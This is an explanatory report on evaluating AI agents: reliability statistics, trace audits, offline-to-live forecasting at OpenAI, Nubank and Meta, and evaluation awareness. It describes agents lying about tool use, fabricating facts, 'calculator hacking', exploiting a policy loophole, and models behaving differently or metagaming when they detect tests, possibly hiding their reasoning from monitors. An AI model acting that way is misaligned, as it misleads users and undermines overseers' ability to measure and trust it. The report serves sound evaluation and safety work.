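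Small differences early in a run can decide its result. In two attempts at one task, a model at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (pieces of text), then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one attempt and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first wording led it to search a single file and change the wrong place, while the second led it to search more widely and make a correct repair.

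Lowering the temperature is a poor remedy. It did not remove the variation, and with one scaffold it cut the success rate of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who lowers the temperature only for the test is measuring a different agent from the one customers will use.

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averages over the tasks in the suite. If task i has a success rate of pᵢ, it contributes 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ to the pass@k average and pᵢᵏ to the pass^k average.

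An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or 42%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is (1³ + 0.5³) / 2, or 56%.

| | Agent A: 75% on every task | Agent B: 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 98% | 94% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 56% |

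Cubing the mean would therefore give the wrong pass^3 for agent B. The difference also affects repairs, because B's developers know which half of the tasks to work on, whereas A could fail on any task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is zero for A and one third for B.

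A task's true success rate is unknown in practice, so pass^k has to be estimated from repeated attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate it as the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With four successes in five attempts, there are ten possible groups of three, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. In this example, cubing 80% would give 51%. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is the fraction of groups that contain at least one success.

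Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one good answer is enough, as when a developer can try several versions of some code, and pass^k where customers expect the same service every time.

Repeated tests of the shop's identity rule also help estimate a persistent fraudster's chance of success. If the agent correctly refuses an unverified customer 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A fraudster who starts ten chats therefore has about a 65% chance of getting at least one payment.

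### Reading the traces

A grader's verdict may be right for the wrong reason. In the shop's suite, the agent might try to refund an unverified customer and fail only because the refund tool timed out. The database would contain no refund, so a check on the final state would pass the run, even though the trace would show that the agent had ignored the rule.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited 84 passes that agents had recorded on a benchmark of professional tasks. They checked whether the grader gave the same verdict when rerun on the saved output, whether the answer came from work visible in the trace, whether the agent's claims about its work were true, and whether five repeat runs gave similar scores. Only 19 passes met all four conditions. The other 65 were not necessarily undeserved, because a pass also failed the audit if its grader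 could not be rerun offline. But the score alone was weak evidence that an agent could do the task reliably.

Traces can also show when an agent failed because of a flaw in the test. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, but an Anthropic researcher found that the grading was too rigid, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that no agent could reproduce exactly. In one case, 96.12 was marked wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991…. After fixes to the benchmark and a change of scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

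Much of that rise came from the scaffold. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% with the original scaffold, and its page *Claude Code* lists 77.78% for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About 36 of the 53 points therefore came with the new scaffold, leaving about 17 for the corrected grading. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now describes the benchmark as solved. The original 42% was misleading partly because the grading was faulty and partly because readers could mistake one agent's score for the limit of the model inside it.

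Such errors can affect a large part of a suite. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Leaving out the faulty tasks significantly improved accuracy across the models.

In other cases people disagree about the right answer. The airline loophole that Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench involved a basic economy ticket, which the airline does not allow customers to change. The benchmark expected the agent to refuse, but the model upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flights. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". In the model's system card, Anthropic lists it under "policy loophole discovery".

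The shop could face the same question if its agent split a $180 refund into two payments of $90 to avoid asking a supervisor. Each payment is under the $100 limit, but the shop probably wants approval for the total. If so, it should rewrite the rule to cover the total refunded on an order and add this case to the suite. If it marked the run as a failure without changing the rule, the agent and its developers would have to guess what the shop meant.

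### Setting a release rule

Suppose agent B attempts each of 100 tasks five times and succeeds in 375 of the 500 runs, a score of 75%. The shop wants to release the agent only if it would succeed on at least 70% of tasks like these. To decide, the shop needs the *standard error*, which measures how much the score would typically change if the test were repeated with a new sample of tasks.

Treating the 500 runs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 points. This is too small, because five attempts at one task provide less evidence about other tasks than single attempts at five different tasks would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the attempts at each task first and then calculating the standard error from the task averages. For agent B, the calculation has three steps:

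1. Half the tasks have success rates 25 points above the mean and half have rates 25 points below it. The variance between tasks is therefore 0.25², or 0.0625.
2. Chance adds no variance on the tasks that always succeed, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per attempt on the others. The average is 0.125, which falls to 0.025 after averaging five attempts.
3. The standard error is √((0.0625 + 0.025) / 100), or 3.0 points.

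A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. The bottom of this interval is 71.2% with the incorrect calculation and 69.2% with the correct one. If the shop requires at least 70%, the agent passes only with the incorrect calculation, so the shop should hold the release or collect more evidence.

More attempts at the same tasks would help only a little, because differences between tasks would keep the standard error at 2.5 points even with unlimited attempts. Running 500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.9. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) suggests three or five attempts per input where a team has the resources. It estimates the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of inputs from the suite, keeping all the attempts at each input together.

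If the shop cares only about these 100 tasks, a different standard error applies to agent B's score: 1.6 points, which reflects only the chance variation between runs of the same suite. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks with five attempts at each, calculates the variation between attempts separately from the variation due to the choice of tasks. If a report doesn't say which kind of error bar it gives, readers can't tell whether the result applies only to the tasks tested or also to similar ones.

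Bjarnason and colleagues used the variation between repeated passes through a fixed benchmark to work out how many passes it takes to compare two agents. With the typical variation they observed, detecting a real improvement of two points with 80% probability takes about nine passes through all 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A two-point gain that developers announce after a single pass may therefore be due to chance.

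When the shop compares two versions of its agent, it should run both on the same tasks and analyse the difference on each task. Suppose each version's score has a standard error of 3.0 points and the new version scores 7 points higher. If the shop treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% margin on the difference is 8.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. But many of the same tasks are probably difficult for both versions. If their task scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 5.9 points and the gain is statistically significant.

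The average can still hide tasks that got worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) marks each task by whether the agent solved it on every attempt, then tests whether a change to the agent made more tasks reliable than it made unreliable. A new version of the shop's agent may not be worth releasing if it handles lost parcels better but has begun to mishandle simple returns.

Rule violations need a separate threshold. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious failures, and they suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before releasing an agent. The shop could require a lower confidence limit of at least 70% on legitimate requests and no payments to unverified customers, so that extra politeness could not offset an improper payment.

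### What a clean result shows

Suppose the shop runs its suite and finds no such payments. If the true violation rate were p, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 runs, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as three divided by the number of runs.

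The upper limit depends on the runs being independent. The shop might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 100 tasks 30 times. If the agent's weakness is one particular excuse that none of the 100 tasks contains, the repetitions will never reveal it. In the extreme case, each task always gives the same result, so the shop has only 100 independent observations and the upper limit is about 3%.

The limit also applies only to the suite's mix of inputs. If the grader misses half of all violations, the limit doubles to 0.2%. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently with real customers.

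Even a representative suite will probably miss very rare failures. If the agent breaks a rule in one live run out of 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 representative runs is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The shop would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance. At 10,000 live requests a day, the same failure would occur about once every ten days. Testers could find it much sooner with tasks designed to provoke it, but those tasks would not measure how often it happens to customers.

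A suite that the agent always passes can still show when a change has broken something, but it can no longer show improvement. Anthropic calls this saturation. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose above 80% within about a year, leaving mostly the hardest tasks, so large advances in ability began to show up as small gains in score. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's tests used single attempts at coding problems and missed the model's progress on longer work.

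Anthropic recommends keeping saturated tasks as a *regression suite* and writing harder tasks to measure progress. Developers run the regression suite after every change and expect the agent to pass almost all of it. The shop might keep its simple refund tasks in the regression suite and add harder tasks involving customers with several orders, partial refunds and conflicting records.

### AlphaEval's tasks from seven companies

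*AlphaEval* applied much of this process to work at real companies. Its researchers spent about a month with each partner, watching how people did the work and asking experts to supply or confirm the answers. One partner said it needed to convert Word documents into a data format, but meetings revealed that the task involved a chain of reasoning about the timing of visits in clinical trials. The researchers then turned each requirement into a package with instructions, input files and a scoring program, and revised the tasks three or four times per company.

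The 94 tasks cover six fields: recruitment, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. The researchers tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100. Opus 4.6 scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. A company that tests a model in one product can't assume the result will hold in another.

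Average scores ranged from 30.0 in recruitment to 62.0 in technology research. In one recruitment task, agents had to choose six of 24 applicants, and the scoring program compared their choices with the company's real interview decisions. These decisions are a fixed reference but not necessarily correct, since another recruiter might have chosen differently. A low score could reflect poor judgement by the agent or a preference the company never wrote down.

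*AlphaEval* repeated the full benchmark three times for its best combination and reports a 95% interval of ±1.83 points. That figure is the standard deviation of the three scores, so the interval is too narrow. The usual calculation for a mean of three results gives about ±4.5 points. The 11-point gap between Claude Code and Codex still looks substantial, but the 2.6-point lead over the same model in Cursor, another coding product, could easily be due to chance.

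The grading results were more reassuring. On 1,000 scoring decisions, the automated judge agreed with one expert 85.0% of the time and the other 89.7%. The experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time, so replacing the judge with a person would not have removed the disagreement.

Some procurement tasks had no solution that met all the requirements. In most of these runs, the agents made up a "best effort" answer instead of saying that the problem was impossible. The shop should include similar cases in its suite, such as a customer who is owed a refund but whose original card is closed, when policy allows no other payment method. The agent should explain the problem and pass the case to a person, and a suite of only solvable requests would never test this.

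Several of *AlphaEval*'s partners also raised their standards during the project as the agents improved. If the shop does the same, it should regrade its saved runs of the old version with the new graders before comparing scores. Otherwise a better agent could appear to have got worse.

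## Finding out whether offline results predict live behaviour

A company can check whether a suite score predicts how an agent will behave with customers by treating the score as a forecast. Before release, the shop would write down the rate it expects, for example 20 identity violations per 10,000 requests in the second week. After release, it would apply the same grader to that week's traffic and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

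The grader has to stay the same throughout, and the forecast has to be compared with a baseline, such as the assumption that nothing will change. If the previous version broke the rule 19 times per 10,000 requests and the new one does so 20 times, a forecast of 20 is accurate, but assuming no change would have been almost as accurate.

OpenAI, Nubank and Meta have each compared offline results with live ones. OpenAI replayed real conversations with a new model, Nubank used simulated customers, and Meta adjusted scores from a fixed set of cases to match past experiments.

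### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, starts from conversations that users had with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent user messages, each with the conversation leading up to it (the *prefix*), and discard everything that came afterwards.
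2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate in the simulated replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's live traffic and compare.

The method regenerates only one reply because the rest of the recorded conversation may not fit the new reply. For example, if the shop's old agent asked for an order number and the new agent asks for an email address, the customer's recorded answer makes no sense. Stopping after one reply avoids this but can miss failures that develop over several turns. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

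The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample excluded business accounts, API use, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the live rates describe only part of the traffic. A GPT-5 judge graded replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or conversations, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

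### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did well at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which were selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. When a behaviour's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

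Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The models never failed on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The misses still point to a real weakness, because a small set of hard prompts can't detect a change in a behaviour it never elicits.

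Forecasts of the actual rates also look accurate at first. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to forecasting 15 or about 7 cases when the true number is 10. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale, across 20 categories and three releases.

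However, GPT-5.4's live rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well with them. In the published figures, the correlation with those rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's live rates.

Williams and colleagues had registered a comparison with this no-change assumption in advance, and the simulation did not win it. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours had a large effect on the average:

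| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. This counts in the simulation's favour, because predicting change matters most when rates do change. But the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and a company learns which ones changed only after release.

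A second registered test compared the simulation's rates with estimates from the hard prompts. The simulation did better (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, though before looking at the live results.

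The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas an estimate that assumed no change would have been about three times too low. An error this large could lead a company to release a model with a problem it believed it had nearly eliminated.

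The search for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated replies would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which OpenAI already knew about when it ran the test. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, so adversarial tests are still needed for rare disasters.

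### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different requests or because the simulation differs from the live system. The shop could separate the two causes with one extra replay. Suppose it replays last month's conversations through its new agent and forecasts 12 violations per 10,000 runs, but the live rate is 36. It then replays the new agent's live conversations through the same agent and finds 18.

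- Between 12 and 18, only the source of the conversations changed. The new mix of prefixes therefore accounts for a factor of 1.5.
- Between 18 and 36, the agent and the source of the conversations are the same. The remaining factor of 2 comes from differences between the simulated and live environments.

If we ignore chance variation, these two errors together make up the threefold error. They can also cancel out. If the second replay had given 24 and the live rate had been 12, the forecast would have been exactly right even though each error was a factor of two.

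When Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was using different software from the live system to generate the simulated replies, and they have since corrected this. Later forecasts are needed to test whether the correction removes the large misses.

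Changes in traffic still matter. For a typical category, the live rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available. Even recent conversations would not show how customers will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.

### Replaying agents that use tools

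Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but replaying a refund conversation with the real payment tool could pay the customer twice. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model supply the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

The model that imitated the tools did much better when it could consult evidence about the original environment: the tool results from the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only network services. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked this evidence and 49.5% of the time when it had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

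This shows that the simulated runs looked realistic to one judge, but a plausible tool result can still be wrong. If the simulated payment tool always reports success, the shop can't learn what its agent tells customers when the real tool times out. Replaying GPT-5.4's own runs gave misbehaviour rates close to its live ones, which is better evidence. Williams and colleagues also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but did not compare them with its later live rates.

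OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The history that an agent sees can also affect a replay. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored agents that operate phone apps by comparing their actions with steps recorded by people. In one version, the history always contained the recorded steps. The other version used the agent's own action and reasoning wherever the agent had chosen the recorded step. Across six models, scores from the second version tracked success in an interactive test environment more closely. The comparison involved no real users, but it suggests that an agent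 may act differently when its history contains somebody else's decisions.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They took about 100,000 conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in live traffic.

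The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. A company could not use such imprecise forecasts to tell whether a problem will double, but it could use them to distinguish common failures from rare ones. In a separate comparison, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

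WildChat was least accurate on the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in these categories about 37 times as large as in the others. They also give an average error of 3.6 times across all dishonesty and similar categories, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The 37-fold figure is therefore better treated as a warning than as a precise estimate. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and very few resembled a long task with tools.

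Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's system of simulated audits, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Both rankings could reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts, and Sheahan and Carroll had no live data from the other companies to check this.

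### Simulated customers at Nubank

Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, screens versions of its customer-service agents with simulated customers, so each test can cover a whole conversation instead of a single reply. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator, Snowglobe, which creates customers, each with a problem, a writing style and a plan for the conversation. Snowglobe intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns invented results consistent with earlier ones. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

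One study tested how realistic its simulated customers were by comparing 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and they took six turns instead of three. Seven experts tried to distinguish 50 real conversations from 50 simulated ones and were right in 77 of the 100 cases. By a measure of similarity in meaning, though, the simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than conversations on other topics were.

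For screening, it matters more whether the simulator ranks versions correctly. Five automated judges scored every conversation for failures such as not checking the customer's details. The average failure scores were:

| Version | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74, compared with −0.09 for a simpler simulator built from direct prompts.

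However, the correlation is based on only four versions. They form six pairs, and the simulation ordered five of the pairs correctly. Four of the 24 possible orderings do at least that well, so a random ordering would do so one time in six. The thousands of conversations make each version's score more precise, but they don't increase the number of versions being compared.

Alcobaça and colleagues then used the simulator to improve a new agent that handled a wider range of card problems. The fifth version made unnecessary transfers to human staff in 16.0% of simulated conversations, down from 22.4% for the first. In a live A/B test, the new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. A satisfaction score, the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, rose by 36.69 points.

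These are large improvements for customers, but they don't confirm the screening result. The screen compared the fifth version of the new agent with its first, while the A/B test compared the new agent with the old card-delivery agent. The two live agents differed in scope as well as in the change tested in the simulator. To check the screening result, Nubank would have had to compare the first and fifth versions on live customers.

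A later test came closer. Nubank screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to replace GPT-5.2. In simulation, the new model failed less often to complete conversations (22.6% against 37.6%) but much more often to retrieve the right information (35.2% against 2.4%). The team improved the new model's prompt before the live test. In that test, the new model raised the share of customers served without human help by 8.82 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

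The simulation therefore helped Nubank find a better agent and exposed a serious weakness before customers encountered it. The published results can't show how often the simulation rejects good versions, because the rejected versions never reached customers. Because its tool results are invented, the simulation also doesn't test the real systems, including their delays, stored data and side effects.

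### Meta's calibrated score

Meta's approach uses past experiments to learn how offline scores relate to live results. The company wants to know which changes to its conversational assistant deserve a place in an A/B test, since each takes a week and uses up traffic. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, argue that three things have to line up before an offline score can help:

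- The behaviour that the scorer learns to predict must reflect the live result that the company cares about. The scorer learned to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours, while the live result was engagement over seven days.
- The scorer must respond to meaningful differences in how new assistants behave, including behaviour absent from its training data.
- The test cases, and the method of combining their scores, must preserve the differences that appear in live experiments.

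The order matters because a later step can't correct a mistake in an earlier one. For example, if returning within six hours is the wrong outcome to predict, better test cases will only measure that outcome more precisely.

Each candidate answered 4,832 fixed prompts from past conversations, and the scorer rated the replies. A formula combined the difference in scores with three other facts known before the experiment, including whether the candidate came from a higher or lower model tier than the version already in use. Li and colleagues fitted this formula to earlier experiments and then kept it fixed.

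They judged the formula by its decisions. It predicted a rise if the whole interval around its offline estimate was above zero, predicted a fall if the whole interval was below zero, and otherwise made no call. Li and colleagues read the live results in the same way. The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight later experiments:

| Result | Calibrated score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Call in the right direction | 58 | 24 |
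| Call in the wrong direction | 0 | 31 |
| Call, but no clear live effect | 17 | 17 |
| No call, but a clear live effect | 10 | 13 |
| No call and no clear live effect | 28 | 28 |

The headline measure, F1, combines the share of calls that were right with the share of clear live effects that the method found. The calibrated score made 75 calls, of which 58 were right, and 68 comparisons had a clear live effect. Its F1 was therefore 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the raw score. It usefully made no calls in the wrong direction, but the other 17 calls were still errors because those comparisons had no clear live effect.

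Most of the improvement came from one piece of information, the model tier. In the 35 comparisons between different tiers, 31 of the raw score's 32 calls were in the wrong direction, while all 33 of the calibrated score's calls were correct. In an earlier batch of experiments, removing the tier from the formula brought the wrong-direction calls back. In the 78 comparisons within one tier, calibration raised correct calls only from 23 to 25 and F1 from 63.0% to 66.7%, a gain that could be due to chance.

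This matters because Meta uses the score mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, which usually belong to the same tier. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that they chose their analysis after the outcomes were known and that comparisons within an experiment often share a control group. When every experiment counts equally, F1 falls to 63.0%. The study covered only completed experiments, so it can't show how many good candidates the score would have screened out.

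Li and colleagues also tested whether simulated users would help. With 1,000 selected cases, continuing each conversation for three turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but they had chosen three turns using the same data. In a broader comparison, the gain was 6.6 points and could again have been due to chance.

Even a perfect forecast of engagement would tell us little about whether an agent follows its rules. If the shop's agent falsely tells a customer that her refund has gone through, she may well come back within six hours to ask where the money is, and the scorer would count her return as a success. Li and colleagues make the same general point and advise against using the score as a measure of users' welfare or as the basis for a launch.

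### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that its input comes from a test. If the model then behaves differently, offline results may not predict how it behaves with real users, even if the tester chose the tasks carefully.

Suppose the shop's agent pays unverified customers in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the tasks in the suite as tests, its measured violation rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If it mistakes 5% of similar live requests for tests, its live rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%, more than three times the rate measured in the suite.

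Nobody can directly observe what the agent has recognised, so Williams and colleagues used three indirect measures on GPT-5.2. First, they gave the model a complete conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. Second, they had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that this was a test of its alignment. Third, they looked for *metagaming*, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, for example by reasoning about whether somebody will check its logs.

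| Measure | Live traffic | Deployment Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for exploiting flawed scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The replayed conversations looked much more like live traffic than the other tests did. The first measure shows only what the model can work out when asked, and the model often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Some real users also test a model's abilities or paste in homework, which explains many of the "tests" the model found in live traffic.

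The test averages combine data sets with very different rates. The 26.80% covers 15 data sets, eight of which produced no statements about being in an alignment test. Nearly all of these statements came from one large set about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.68%. The shop should therefore measure awareness separately for each group of tasks, since one unrealistic group could account for most of it.

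A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Researchers can use *probes* to check whether the model's internal activity differs between test prompts and real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate the two in all six open-weight models it studied. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe would rate the test prompt as more likely to be a test over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a model may represent the difference without using it to decide what to do.

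It is harder to establish how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Comparing violation rates between tests that the model recognises and tests that it doesn't is not enough, because the tests may also differ in difficulty. Experiments that change the model's reasoning are more informative. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which reasoning about being in a test reduced models' secret rule-breaking, while removing that reasoning could increase it.

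Models that recognise they are being tested don't always behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training for capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, but misbehaviour stayed high or increased in many of the tests. A model may recognise a test but guess wrongly about what earns a good score, for instance by concluding that the tester wants it to follow every instruction, including a dangerous one.

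Two other studies from 2026 give reasons not to use a single awareness score. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). How well a model detected tests was mostly unrelated to how much its behaviour changed or how easily researchers could control it. Presenting harmful requests as hypothetical reduced firm refusals by 5.8 percentage points, so an artificial setting can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates suspicion of a safety test from suspicion of a capability test. Models refused more often when they showed either kind of suspicion than when they showed none. The overall rate of awareness can change while the rate of suspecting a safety test stays the same.

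Companies have begun to account for models recognising tests when they publish results. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a suite of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often said that it recognised the tests and Anthropic expected that it recognised many others without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that tests could largely be told apart from real use by its internal activity. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

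Live traffic provides a baseline for how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam did so about as often on most of its safety tests as on real prompts. The exception was a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

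Training can make the problem harder to see. In one test that gave o3 a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its calculations. In live use, they confirmed metagaming by hand in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and, like the metagaming rates in the test, count only what the models wrote.

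### Choosing a design

The three designs suit different decisions:

| Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying real conversations | Roughly how common a behaviour will be on recent requests, and whether a large change is likely | How users will respond over several turns, or how the agent will handle new kinds of request |
| Simulated customers with invented tool results | Which versions have serious problems in a whole conversation, without exposing customers to them | The rate among real customers, or faults in the real tools |
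| A score calibrated on past experiments | Which candidates are likely to raise or lower a chosen live measure | Whether the agent follows its rules, unless past live data measured that |

None of the three studies published a forecast of how often a customer-service agent would break a written rule and then checked it after release, so the shop would have to collect that evidence itself. It could use simulated customers to remove versions with obvious faults, then replay a random sample of last week's conversations with the remaining candidate and forecast how often it will break the identity rule. The shop should also record the current version's live rate as a no-change forecast. If the replay forecast is repeatedly less accurate than the no-change forecast over several releases, the shop should stop using replays to predict rates, though they may still be worth running to look for new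 kinds of failure.

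## Recording a deployed agent and reading its signals

To compare a forecast with live behaviour, the shop needs a record of what its agent did. It can't rerun a customer's request, so it has to decide what to record before the agent goes live.

### What to log

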